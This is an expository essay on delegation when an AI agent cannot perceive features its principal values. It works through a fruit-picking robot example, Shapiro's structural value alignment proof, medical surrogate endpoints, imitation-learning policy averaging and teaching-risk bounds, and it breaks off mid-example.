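# Trust and performance when an agent cannot perceive what its principal values

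## What does it mean for an agent not to perceive what its principal values?

When one party delegates a task to another, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. Examples are an employer and an employee, a patient and a surgeon, or a user and the software that books her flights. The agent makes the choices, but the principal's values determine whether the job went well. Most theory of delegation concerns agents that want something their principals do not. But delegation can also go wrong without any conflict of wants, because the agent's senses, or the internal picture it builds from them, may leave out something the principal cares about.

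Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, posed the problem for a user and a machine with "a limited repertoire of percepts and actions". The two lack a common frame, meaning they describe the same situation in different terms. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) noted that work on human-robot interaction still mostly assumed that the robot had access to everything the person might care about.

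A feature is any property of a situation that can affect how good the outcome is. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot carrying a mug of coffee, where the features might include the efficiency of the movement and the angle of the mug. A robot that represents only efficiency will hold the mug at whatever angle is quickest. The perceptual gap is the set of features that the principal values but the agent cannot observe or represent, which for this robot contains only the angle of the mug.

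The gap causes harm by making different situations look alike to the agent. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car that learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car cannot distinguish a street with an ambulance from one without, even though it should pull over in the first case and drive on in the second. It has to do the same thing in both, and more practice in the same simulator will not change that.

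*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by describing a situation as a list of yes-or-no features, and each party observes only some of them. Two situations fall into the same category for a party if they match on every feature that the party observes. The agent's policy assigns one action to each of the agent's categories, so the agent cannot act differently in two situations in the same category.

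### The fruit picker

Suppose a farmer buys a fruit-picking robot that senses the world with lidar, a laser instrument that measures distance. Lidar detects three-dimensional shape but not colour, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention in passing. The farmer cares about colour because it shows which fruit is ripe. In her orchard, 60% of the fruit is ripe. A ripe fruit in the crate is worth +1 to her, an unripe one −2, and a fruit left on the tree 0. Assume for now that ripe and unripe fruit have the same size and shape and hang in the same places, so nothing the robot can measure indicates colour.

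A picker with colour vision takes the ripe fruit and leaves the rest:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 per fruit.

The blind robot sees one category, "fruit", and needs one rule for it. If it picks everything, it earns

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.20 per fruit.

A blind picker earns 0 if it leaves every fruit on the tree and averages −0.20 if it picks them all. If its designers gave it the odds and the payoffs, it will therefore leave them all. Picking at random would earn less than that. Tossing a coin for each fruit averages −0.10, and every other mixture of picking and leaving averages between −0.20 and 0.

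| Picker | Ripe fruit (60%) | Unripe fruit (40%) | Average per fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | picks, +1 | leaves, 0 | 0.60 |
| Blind, knows the odds | leaves, 0 | leaves, 0 | 0 |
| Blind, under orders to pick everything | picks, +1 | picks, −2 | −0.20 |

The last column shows performance, the value the principal actually receives. Over a thousand fruits, the farmer gains 600, gains nothing, or loses 200.

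The sighted picker chooses the best action for each fruit, so the farmer gets the average of those best results, E[max]. The blind picker has to choose one action for all the fruit it cannot tell apart. If it is well informed, it chooses the action with the best average result, which gives the farmer max E. E[max] is never smaller than max E, and the two are equal only when seeing the missing feature would not have changed the choice.

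### Problems that look similar

Sometimes the agent has interests of its own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) mentions a financial adviser who charges fees that clients would rather not pay. The adviser perceives the fees. Similarly, a human picker in the orchard who is paid piece rates might put green fruit in the crate because it also fills the crate. The farmer can fix that by changing the pay. A bonus would not improve the blind robot's picking, because the robot already takes the best action open to it.

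LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that in economic models rival interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. When both sides have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract that aligns even a self-interested agent. If their information differs, they can get a bad result even with identical incentives.

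A different failure occurs when the agent perceives a feature but has not been told that it matters. Shapiro and Gervasio's *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* describes simulated drivers that shared one driving program and one set of sensors, which measured, among other things, the distance to the cars ahead and behind. Only their rewards differed. The "airport driver" lost reward only for straying from its target speed, and it followed closely even though it sensed the gap to the car in front. The "safe driver", which lost reward whenever a collision came near, kept the largest following distance of the group. A passenger who dislikes tailgating therefore needs only a change to the reward. Such a change would not help the blind fruit picker, because its reward already penalises unripe fruit exactly as the farmer would, but it cannot tell which fruits are unripe.

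Sometimes the principal cannot see what the agent sees. Greenwood and colleagues describe a shopping agent that compares an item's price with market trends its user cannot follow, so she cannot judge whether a given purchase was shrewd. Economics has established terms for such problems, and LaCroix lists moral hazard (the principal cannot observe whether the agent's actions serve her), adverse selection (she cannot fully assess the agent's abilities beforehand) and non-verifiability (a third party such as a court cannot confirm what happened, even if the principal saw it). In all three, someone other than the agent lacks information, whereas in the perceptual gap the agent lacks it. The two problems can easily occur together, as they do for this shopper, who also cannot fully put her preferences into words. But a remedy for one may not help with the other. A complete log of the robot's movements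 would let the farmer see everything it did, but it would give the robot no information about colour.

### Where the gap comes from

The simplest reason an agent cannot perceive what its principal values is that it lacks the necessary sensor. On 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi ran over and killed Kit Kat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco. Mission Local (2025) reported that security video shows the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off. In The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), a Waymo spokeswoman confirmed that the cars have no sensors in their undercarriage, and added that human drivers cannot see the road beneath their cars either. Once the car was standing at the kerb, it could not distinguish a cat underneath it from bare asphalt.

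Even in this case, the car may have lacked a memory as well as a sensor. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that a human driver would probably have seen the cat go under the car and understood that it was still there, whereas autonomous vehicles lose track of what drops out of view. Waymo had not answered Mission Local's request for the car's video, so outsiders could not check what its cameras had recorded.

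In other systems, the sensor picks up the signal, but the signal is lost before the decision. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested seven audio language models, which take in recorded speech and answer questions about it, on recordings of volunteers in an experiment that used ice-cold water to cause pain. When the volunteers read out neutral sentences, so that only the voice could convey pain, every model performed at chance. When they spoke their pain rating aloud, the same models scored at least 87.5% on a measure of accuracy that gives each answer class equal weight. In one of the open models, a separately trained classifier could recover pain from the early layers of the network with 74.1% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but its accuracy fell in deeper layers. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) likewise found that audio models encode tone of voice strongly at the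 first stage and differ in how they use it afterwards.

Not every failure of this sort is a perceptual gap, though. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of an audio model that strongly favoured the transcript over the voice. The speaker's identity was still fully recoverable at the point where the language model takes over. The paper concludes that the failure is not perceptual. That seems right, since the model has the feature but the words outweigh it, which makes it more like the airport driver than the blind picker.

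The last source is a value that is hard to record at all, because it is tacit or depends too much on context. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of recommender systems, where a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes "engagement metrics". The system can count clicks and minutes, but nobody has a way to measure meaningful connection, and the user might struggle to say what should be measured.

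The Kit Kat video also contains a contextual case. Before the taxi moved, a woman crouched in front of it and tried to coax the cat out. According to Waymo, the car pulled away once she was out of its path. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that these cars predict the movements of passers-by well and can even read a police officer's hand signals, but that this one probably could not work out that someone crouching to look underneath it might signal a problem. On his account, the car registered where she was but not what her posture meant. This resembles a lost signal, but an engineer can name "pain in the voice" and look for it layer by layer, while nobody can list in advance everything bystanders might do to mean "wait".

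### Trust without performance

In the orchard example, the blind picker that knows the odds leaves every fruit on the tree. The farmer would do the same if she had only a lidar reading to go on, and she can work this out before she deploys the robot. Trust here means a justified expectation, held before deployment, that the agent will choose as the principal would wish, given what it can perceive and do. The farmer can fully trust the picker in this sense, but it is useless to her. She paid for it, and it earns her exactly what she would get by leaving it in the shed.

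Most people would say that they do not trust a colour-blind robot with the fruit, meaning that it will do a bad job. Separating trust from performance is awkward in ordinary speech, but it is useful because the two problems need different repairs. A better objective would not help the robot that leaves everything, since it already has the right one. The robot ordered to pick everything would still score −0.20 even if a colour camera gave it perfect eyesight.

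Shapiro and Gervasio call their version of trust the "be all you can be" guarantee. If the agent's reward is properly related to the user's utility, the agent will do everything it can to maximise that utility, and the user knows this before the agent starts work. The guarantee does not set a minimum for how good the result will be. Shapiro and Schachter therefore treat the quality of the agent's behaviour separately, and offer distinctions that a principal can use to rank it.

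A more recent definition leads to the same conclusion. Herrmann and colleagues say that a principal "totally trusts" an agent if, whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she comes to expect at least *t* as well. They cite an earlier theorem that total trust is equivalent to being willing to delegate any decision to the agent, provided the two share values. When the farmer is in her kitchen, she cannot see the trees. The blind picker gives every fruit a 60% chance of being ripe, and so does she. She therefore totally trusts it, and she neither loses nor gains by delegating. The picker is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the fruits are in fact ripe, but it cannot tell which ones. Once she goes out and looks at the tree herself, she no longer has a reason to defer to it.

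An agent can also perform well when trust in it is not justified. If both blind robots move to an orchard where 90% of the fruit is ripe and the payoffs stay the same, picking everything earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.70 per fruit. The robot that knows the odds picks everything for that reason, while the robot under orders picks everything because it always does. Their crates are identical, so a farmer who looks only at the crates has no grounds for preferring either robot and may well buy the cheaper one. That would be reliance, which means handing over the decision, and people can do that whether or not trust is justified. If the cheaper robot is the one under orders, she will learn the difference when she takes it back to the first orchard, where picking everything loses 0.20 per fruit.

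## Can an agent that does not perceive what matters still be made to serve its principal?

The blind picker that knows the odds already has the right objective and still earns the farmer nothing. She could fix this by fitting a colour camera, but no such sensor exists for many of the things people value. Shapiro and Schachter concluded that a principal can nevertheless always create the conditions for trusting her agent, however little its percepts resemble her own. Their proof is constructive, so it shows how to build a suitable reward.

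### Programming an agent by its reward

The recipe came out of work on Icarus, a language for programming agents that learn. Shapiro and Gervasio credit the result to Shapiro's 2001 Stanford doctoral thesis, *Value-driven agents*, and present it alongside experiments with Icarus. An Icarus program lists what the agent may do in each situation. For example, when a simulated car comes up behind a slower one, the program lets it cruise, slow down or change lanes, but not speed up. When the program allows more than one option, the agent takes the one with the highest expected reward, which it estimates from experience.

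This keeps permissions separate from preferences. The simulated "reckless driver" earned reward for near misses, but it could not ram the car in front because its program did not include that option. If the program determines what is allowed and the reward determines everything else, then whether a user can trust the agent depends on how its reward relates to her own utility (a number that measures how good an outcome is for her). She cannot simply copy her utility into the agent, because it may involve things the agent does not sense.

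The question is more pressing for an agent that learns, because nobody can tell from its program how it will eventually behave. The 2002 paper appeared in *Safe Learning Agents*, a collection from the artificial intelligence society AAAI, alongside papers on safe design for learned controllers and on whether algorithms that never stop learning are safe.

### The condition and the proof

Let *x* stand for the features that enter the agent's reward, *y* for the features that determine the principal's utility *U*, and *d* for the agent's decision or its whole decision rule. For a picker that can feel but not see, *x* might be a fruit's firmness and whether it is in the crate. The farmer's *y* would be the fruit's colour and whether it is in the crate.

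Structural value alignment is the condition that the agent's actions affect the principal's utility only through features that enter the agent's own reward. Shapiro and Gervasio describe it as a conditional independence. Given *x*, the decision *d* carries no further information about *y*:

P(y | x, d) = P(y | x).

Suppose someone hands the farmer a fruit in the dark and tells her that it came from the crate and feels soft. She can estimate the chance that it is ripe. If the condition holds, learning exactly how the robot decided to pick that fruit would not change her estimate.

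The designer then sets the agent's reward for each *x* to the principal's average utility over all the cases that the agent perceives as *x*:

R(x) = E[U(y) | x].

For any decision *d*, the expected reward now works out as follows:

E[R(x) | d] = Σₓ P(x | d) Σᵧ P(y | x) U(y)

= Σₓ P(x | d) Σᵧ P(y | x, d) U(y) = E[U(y) | d].

The first line expands the definition of R. The second uses the independence condition to put *d* back into the inner probability, which makes the sum the principal's expected utility. Expected reward and expected utility are therefore equal for every decision, so any decision that maximises one maximises the other. Shapiro and Gervasio call this result functional value alignment, meaning that the agent always chooses the action the principal would prefer it to choose.

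The derivation requires no assumptions about P(x | d), the chance that a given decision leads to a given *x*, so the designer does not have to know it. The promise can therefore cover an agent that has not yet learned its job. If the robot discovers that a different approach angle lets it reach more soft fruit per hour, the farmer does not need to have foreseen this, as long as the new angle does not change how often soft fruit is ripe. She supplies the link from *x* to *y*, and the robot can learn the link from its actions to *x* by trial and error.

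The independence condition is harder to do without. Two actions might both lead to the same *x* for certain, but to different mixtures of *y*. Since R depends only on *x*, the agent gets the same reward for either action, whatever R is, and so has no reason to take the one the principal prefers.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats a neighbouring problem, in which a robot does not know what the person wants and has to find out. It argues that misalignment in artificial agents comes entirely from this difference in information, because designers who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. The farmer can easily characterise hers: +1 for a ripe fruit in the crate, −2 for an unripe one, and 0 for one left on the tree. But she cannot program it into a machine that has no variable for colour. R is a translation of her utility into terms the machine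 does have.

The paper also cites Kerr's 1975 article on "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Shapiro's method also rewards A to get B, but it avoids the folly, as long as the condition holds, by setting the reward for A equal to A's average worth in units of B.

### A gripper that feels softness

Shapiro and Gervasio describe the construction in two steps. First, the designers equip the agent with surrogates for some of the features the person cares about. A surrogate, usually called a proxy in the field, is a feature the agent can observe that stands in for one it cannot. Second, they run assessment experiments in which the agent and the person face the same situation. The agent registers *x*, the person judges the corresponding *y*, and the agent's reward for *x* becomes the person's expected utility.

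In the orchard, the farmer replaces the robot's gripper with one that senses whether a fruit is soft or firm. Ripe fruit is soft with probability 0.9, unripe fruit with probability 0.2. She does not need to know these figures. She walks along the rows with the robot in daylight, and for each fruit the robot records what it feels while she records what the fruit would be worth to her in the crate. After a thousand typical fruits, 600 ripe and 400 unripe, their joint notes look like this:

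| Robot feels | Ripe | Unripe | Total value if picked | Average, R(pick) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 540 | 80 | 540 − 160 = 380 | 380 / 620 = 0.613 |
| Firm | 60 | 320 | 60 − 640 = −580 | −580 / 380 = −1.526 |

A fruit left on the tree is worth 0, whether it feels soft or firm. The robot therefore picks the soft fruit and leaves the firm fruit. Soft fruit makes up 62% of the total and is worth 0.613 each on average, so the robot earns the farmer 0.62 × 0.613 = 0.38 per fruit, counting the fruit it leaves. Without the gripper it could earn at most 0, and with colour vision it would earn 0.60.

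The farmer only has to say what each fruit is worth when she sees it, without explaining that colour is what matters to her. This is useful when a value is tacit, since people can often judge a case they could not have described in advance. It is less useful when people must wait a long time to see whether they got what they value. A recommender system user who wants meaningful connection cannot rate an evening's feed as the farmer rates a fruit, because she may not know for months whether it led to any.

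The robot is now functionally aligned only with the preference the farmer would have if she knew no more about each fruit than it does. If she sat in her kitchen with only the gripper's readings coming in over the radio, she would give exactly the orders that it carries out by itself. If she followed it around, she would object to 140 of its thousand choices, because it picks 80 unripe fruits and leaves 60 ripe ones.

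Many later definitions of alignment exclude this possibility. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to give users well-founded trust in autonomous systems, describes the ideal as a machine whose best action matches the user's in every state *s*, with both utilities written as functions of the same *s*. If *s* includes colour, the picker fails the test in 14% of cases, and no reward computed from softness could make it pass. If *s* leaves out colour, the farmer's utility can be written only as an average. The survey's definition works for a user and a machine that share a description of the world, but Shapiro and Schachter started from the case in which they do not.

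"Structural" also varies in meaning. LaCroix uses "structural value alignment problem" for the governance question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Shapiro's structural alignment takes one principal's utility as given, so the farmer's customers have no entry in R unless she cares about them.

### Why a suitable reward always exists

The claim that this is always possible, for any user and any agent, is much weaker than it sounds. Shapiro and Gervasio justify it by noting in a parenthesis that *x* can be the full set of the agent's actions and observations. The independence condition then holds automatically, because the agent's decision rule can affect the world only through the agent's actions, so the decision *d* adds nothing to an *x* that already includes them.

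This works even for the original picker with lidar and no gripper. Its *x* consists of "fruit, picked" and "fruit, left", with rewards of −0.20 and 0. The condition holds and the reward is correct, so the robot that leaves all the fruit on the tree is fully aligned, both structurally and functionally. The theorem is this general because it assumes nothing about what the agent can perceive.

In practice, a designer needs to know how much of the agent's history can safely be left out of *x*, because leaving out too much breaks the condition in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose, for this case only, that the gripper's mistakes come from the gripper and not from the fruit, so that a second squeeze gives a fresh reading. The robot has gone round the orchard once and put 540 ripe and 80 unripe fruits in the crate. It then goes round again, when the trees hold 60 ripe and 320 unripe fruits. On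 average, the gripper reports 54 of the ripe and 64 of the unripe fruits as soft, and the robot picks them. The robot estimates the value of this second round as 118 × 0.613, or about 72, but the actual value to the farmer is 54 − 128 = −74.

Every number in the original assessment was right, but "soft" means something different on the second round because the robot has already removed most of the ripe fruit. The decision to go round again therefore affects the farmer's utility other than through *x*. Adding the round number to *x* and assessing each round separately fixes this. "Soft, second round" is worth about −0.63, and a robot with that entry in its reward stops after the first round. The proof does not cover a reward that omits something the agent's actions affect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models this kind of incomplete specification.

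Adding features to *x* can therefore always repair the problem, but someone has to assess each new combination. The value of a soft fruit varies with a standard deviation of about 1, so the average of a hundred soft fruits will usually be within 0.2 of the true 0.613, which is more than enough to show that picking them is worthwhile. With two readings, soft and firm, the farmer would need to inspect two hundred fruits. If she also wants the reward to take account of ten yes-or-no readings from the lidar, there are 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations. At a hundred fruits each, she has to inspect about 205,000, and probably many more, because some combinations will hardly ever turn up. If *x* also has to include the sequence of past readings, the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no reading the robot remembers.

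Shapiro and Gervasio concede that the assessment problem can become "quite large" without good surrogate features, and in 2003 they were still looking for ways to reduce the effort it takes. Their driving simulator was simple, with a car on an endless three-lane loop that had no entrances or exits. Even so, the standard statement of the problem, which includes every feasible action in every situation, contained over 20,000 combinations of state and action. A person would need weeks to judge them all.

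A good surrogate saves work by making the other readings redundant. In the orchard, ripe and unripe fruits have the same size and shape, so the farmer can leave the lidar readings out of *x*. If large soft fruits were ripe more often than small soft ones, softness would indicate ripeness more reliably under a rule of picking only large fruits, and the reward would have to include size too. The designer therefore needs some idea of why the surrogate is correlated with the valued feature before she can decide what else to assess. The constructive proof does not provide that knowledge, only a laborious way to manage without it.

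### What the guarantee depends on

The proof explains the "be all you can be" guarantee, that an aligned agent will do everything it can for its user, and shows what would have to go wrong for the guarantee to fail.

Errors in the farmer's assessments would not necessarily change what the robot does. If a fraction *p* of the soft fruits is ripe, picking one is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, which is positive whenever more than two thirds are ripe. The true figure is 87%, so the farmer could misjudge many fruits and the robot would still make the same choices. The robot can tolerate these errors because it only needs to know whether the reward is positive. If it had to decide whether a soft fruit at the top of the tree was worth the time it takes to reach, it would also need to know the size of the reward, and an error of 0.2 could then change its decision.

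An unstable link between *x* and *y* is a more serious threat, because the assessments can go out of date without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose the farmer assesses the fruit in high season, then sends the robot out early the next year, when only 20% is ripe. As before, 90% of ripe fruit and 20% of unripe fruit is soft, so a thousand fruits include 180 soft ripe ones and 160 soft unripe ones. The robot picks all 340 and, from the old assessments, calculates a gain of about 208, but the farmer loses 140. She would have done better if the robot had picked nothing, and with these payoffs that remains true until about 31% of the fruit is ripe.

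The robot cannot discover this from its own experience. Fewer soft fruits turn up than before, which is a clue, but the reward for each one stays at 0.613 because its designers set it there. In this scheme, learning means getting better at collecting R. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that in Icarus the user and agent interacted only at design time, and they proposed letting passengers correct the simulated driver on the road.

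Herrmann and colleagues' framework helps describe what went wrong. A principal deciding whether to delegate has to consider the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the kinds of problems it can access and solve. The number 0.613 mixes the first two, because it combines the farmer's values, +1 and −2, with an estimate that 87% of soft fruits are ripe. Early in the season her values are unchanged and only the estimate is wrong, but a robot that stores the single number cannot revise one without the other. It would be better to store them separately, so that the farmer can update the estimate when the season changes without changing the values. This alters Shapiro's recipe as written but not its mathematics, since the robot can calculate the single number itself.

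The third requirement is that the agent actually maximises R. The proof establishes which decision is best for the principal, but that doesn't help an agent that cannot find that decision. An experiment by Shapiro and Gervasio illustrates this, although they present it as a result about the speed of learning. They gave two simulated drivers the same reward. One could choose any feasible action in any situation, which produced the 20,000 combinations mentioned above, while the other followed a hand-written program that left only 24. They expected the second driver to learn faster but end up with less reward, because its program ruled out many policies. It learned about a hundred times faster and was still ahead after 250,000 learning steps, by which point the first driver had not learned how to use its wider choice of actions to do better.

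Both drivers were equally aligned in the structural sense, because alignment is a property of the reward and they had the same one. Yet a passenger would have been worse off with the less restricted driver. The guarantee of "everything it possibly can" is very weak if it covers only what the agent manages to learn. If it means the best policy open to the agent in principle, neither driver had been shown to deliver it. Shapiro proved that the learning algorithm converges, but the proof relies on the usual Markov assumptions (roughly, that the agent's current state contains everything relevant to what happens next). An agent with a perceptual gap may well violate them. In the second round of the orchard, for example, the value of a soft reading depends on which fruits the robot took earlier.

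A blind picker, a picker with a soft-fruit gripper and a picker with colour vision can all meet these three requirements, although their performance is 0, 0.38 and 0.60 per fruit respectively. The guarantee is still worth having because a farmer who knows that her robot is aligned can look for improvements in its sensors and skills without wondering whether it is working towards something else.

### Surrogate endpoints in medical trials

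Medical statisticians had arrived at nearly the same condition more than a decade earlier, for a different purpose. A trial of a cancer drug may take years to show whether patients live longer. Investigators would like to measure something that changes sooner, such as the size of the tumour, and use it as a surrogate endpoint in place of survival. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when they may do so. A surrogate is valid, on his definition, if a test of whether the treatment has no effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it has no effect on the true endpoint. To make this checkable, he required that the treatment tell us nothing more about the true endpoint once we know the surrogate:

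P(true endpoint | surrogate, treatment) = P(true endpoint | surrogate).

If the treatment is *d*, the surrogate *x* and the true endpoint *y*, this criterion is structural value alignment. It requires that patients whose tumours have shrunk by the same amount have the same prospects, whichever drug they took. A drug that shrinks tumours but damages the heart fails the criterion, as does the robot's second round, because the action affects what people care about through a path that the surrogate does not measure.

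The two conditions have different purposes, however. An investigator uses Prentice's criterion to find out whether a treatment works at all, so the surrogate only has to indicate correctly whether there is an effect. The designer of an agent needs a number for every situation because the agent will use those numbers to choose among many actions, so Shapiro's method needs the assessment step as well as the independence condition.

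A proposed surrogate can fail Prentice's criterion, and one that passes for one drug may fail for another that works by a different mechanism. The designer of an agent can always satisfy Shapiro's criterion by adding the agent's own actions to *x*. An investigator could likewise satisfy Prentice's trivially by defining the surrogate as "tumour size together with the drug taken", but she would then have to find out how long patients live at each tumour size on each drug, which is the long trial she was hoping to avoid. Similarly, a designer who puts every action and observation into *x* has to measure the principal's utility for every combination of them.

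Prentice's last requirement was that the surrogate carry some information about the true endpoint. A coin toss satisfies the independence equation when the treatment does not affect survival, because the toss is unrelated to both. But nobody would accept a coin toss as an endpoint, because it would not show the effect of a treatment that did work. Structural alignment has no such requirement. A lidar reading that identifies an object only as fruit carries no more information about ripeness than the coin toss does about survival, yet a picker that has only such readings can still be perfectly aligned with the farmer.

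## How much can the principal lose?

Decision theorists measure the loss from a missing feature by the value of information, which is the best score an agent can reach with the feature minus the best it can reach without it. A robot with only lidar has no proxy and can earn nothing, so a colour sensor is worth 0.60 per fruit to it. If the robot has a gripper that feels softness and already earns 0.38, the same sensor adds only 0.60 − 0.38 = 0.22. Both figures are upper limits, because a real sensor would misjudge some fruit. A sensor that costs 0.30 per fruit could therefore pay for itself on the robot with only lidar, but not on the one with the gripper.

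The loss also depends on the share of ripe fruit in the orchard, *p*. A sighted picker earns *p*, while a blind one earns the higher of 3*p* − 2, from picking everything, and 0, from leaving everything. The sensor is worth 0.20 to the blind robot when 20% of the fruit is ripe, 0.67 when two thirds is ripe, and 0.20 again at 90%. The farmer cares about colour equally in all these orchards, but when nearly all the fruit is ripe, or nearly all unripe, seeing the colour would rarely change the robot's choice because a single rule is right for most of the fruit.

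These figures assume that the robot makes the best use of what it senses, which requires knowing the odds and the payoffs. Often nobody can write those down, so the robot learns by watching someone do the job, and the loss can then be larger than its blindness alone would cause.

### Copying someone who sees more

Suppose the lidar robot follows the farmer for a season while she harvests by eye. Imitation learning trains an agent to do what an expert did in the same situation, but two fruits that the robot cannot tell apart may look different to her. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) worked out what standard training produces in such cases in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*.

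Every fruit looks alike to the robot, and it sees the farmer pick 60% of them. Let *q* be the probability that the robot picks a fruit. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever she did, which averages

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

This penalty is smallest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The robot therefore learns to pick six fruits in ten at random, and earns

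0.6 × (−0.20) = −0.12 per fruit.

The farmer would do better to leave it in the shed. It falls short of her own harvest by 0.72 per fruit, of which blindness accounts for 0.60 and copying for the other 0.12. Weihs and colleagues call the general result policy averaging. For each observation *o*, the copy's policy is the average of the expert's policies over all the states *s* that look like *o*:

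π_copy(o) = E[π_expert(s) | o].

If a designer removed the randomness by making the robot always take the action that the farmer took more often, the robot would pick everything and earn −0.20. Her choices show that most fruit is worth picking, but not that she loses twice as much from an unripe fruit as she gains from a ripe one. The assessment experiments that Shapiro and Gervasio described avoid this problem because the farmer reports what each fruit is worth to her.

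A proxy reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. The farmer picks 87% of the fruits that feel soft and 16% of those that feel firm. If a robot with the gripper copies those rates, it earns about 0.24 per fruit, but it could earn 0.38 from the same readings.

Copying an expert can also keep an agent from finding its own best option. In an example by Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces several doors. The first opens only with a long code and gives a reward of 1. The others need no code, but one of them, chosen afresh each time, gives 2 and the rest give −2. An expert who knows the good door opens it at once. An agent without that knowledge should learn the code and collect 1, but if it copies the expert, it opens one of the uncoded doors at random. With four doors, that earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.67 on average. Further training by reward does not easily correct this, because the agent would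 first have to enter the right code by chance, never having seen anyone enter it.

The same thing happens when an agent could find out what it is missing. Weihs and colleagues imagine a corridor with the goal at one end and an agent in the middle that sees only a short distance. The agent should walk to one end, look, and turn round if necessary. But the expert it imitates already knows where the goal is, and heads left half the time and right half the time. The agent can't see which way is correct, so it learns to move left or right at random at every step. If the corridor extends 20 cells each way and the agent can see one cell ahead, it takes 19² = 361 steps on average to bring an end into view, compared with 19 if it walked straight. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that the expert never demonstrates the exploration that a less informed learner needs. In the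 orchard, a farmer who can see colour has no reason to squeeze the fruit, so an agent that copies the farmer won't learn to squeeze it either.

### Teaching risk

Policy averaging describes one common way of training. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) looks for a limit on the loss of any learner that reproduces a demonstration in every respect it can perceive.

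They describe each state *s* by a list of numbers φ(s), its features. The teacher's reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = ⟨w, φ(s)⟩, where the weight vector *w* is scaled to length 1. For a policy π, μ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy collects over time, with later steps counting for less. The policy's performance is ⟨w, μ(π)⟩. The learner observes only Aφ(s). The matrix *A*, which they call the learner's worldview, can drop features or blend several into one.

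Some changes in the totals make no difference to what the learner observes. They form the kernel of *A*, written ker A, and amount to the directions in which the learner is blind. The teaching risk is the most that the teacher's reward can change for one unit of movement in a blind direction:

ρ = max ⟨w, v⟩ over all v in ker A with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

We can picture the blind directions as a floor and *w* as an arrow with its tail on the floor. With the light directly overhead, ρ is the length of the arrow's shadow, or the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the floor. It ranges from 0, when the arrow is upright and nothing the learner misses matters to the teacher, to 1, when the arrow lies flat and nothing the learner observes matters to her.

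For the fruit picker, the features are the numbers of ripe and unripe fruits in the crate. Their weights are 1 and −2, both divided by √5 to give the arrow length 1. Lidar registers only the total number of fruits, so the robot cannot tell when a ripe fruit replaces an unripe one, which is a change in the direction (1, −1)/√2. The risk is (1 + 2)/(√5 × √2) = 0.95.

The simplest performance bound follows almost at once. Call the teacher's totals μ(T) and the learner's μ(L), and suppose that they match perfectly in the learner's view, so that Aμ(T) = Aμ(L). Their difference then lies in ker A. It equals its own length times some unit vector *v* in ker A, and ⟨w, v⟩ cannot be larger than ρ. Therefore

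|⟨w, μ(T) − μ(L)⟩| ≤ ρ × ‖μ(T) − μ(L)‖.

The farmer's crate receives 0.6 ripe and 0 unripe fruits per fruit on the trees, and the random picker's receives 0.36 and 0.24. These lists are 0.34 apart, and 0.95 × 0.34 = 0.32. Multiplying by √5 to return to the farmer's own units gives a bound of 0.72, which exactly equals her loss because the robot has only one blind direction.

Theorem 1 extends the bound to a learner that matches the demonstration only approximately. If ‖A(μ(T) − μ(L))‖ < ε, the gap in true performance is less than

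ε/σ(A) + ρD.

Here *D* is the largest distance between the totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which *A* scales any direction perpendicular to the blind ones. A small σ(A) means the learner perceives some feature only faintly, so a mismatch that looks small to it may be large.

Haug and colleagues also considered how the best policy looks to the learner. According to their Proposition 1, if ρ > 0, a truly optimal policy π* looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, apart from the trivial one that values nothing. Theorem 2 limits how bad it has to look. For some set of learner's weights *u* of length 1,

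max ⟨u, Aμ(π)⟩ − ⟨u, Aμ(π*)⟩ ≤ D × ‖A‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where the maximum is over all policies π and ‖A‖ is the most that *A* can stretch a vector of length 1. If ρ is small, the learner can find a reward of its own under which the best policy is nearly optimal. As ρ approaches 1, the right-hand side grows without limit and the theorem promises nothing.

### Why the best demonstration can teach the worst policy

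Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at each step. Before normalisation, the reward weights are (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1). The best policy is to move right to cell 5 and then alternate between cells 4 and 5, which averages 0.75 per step in the long run.

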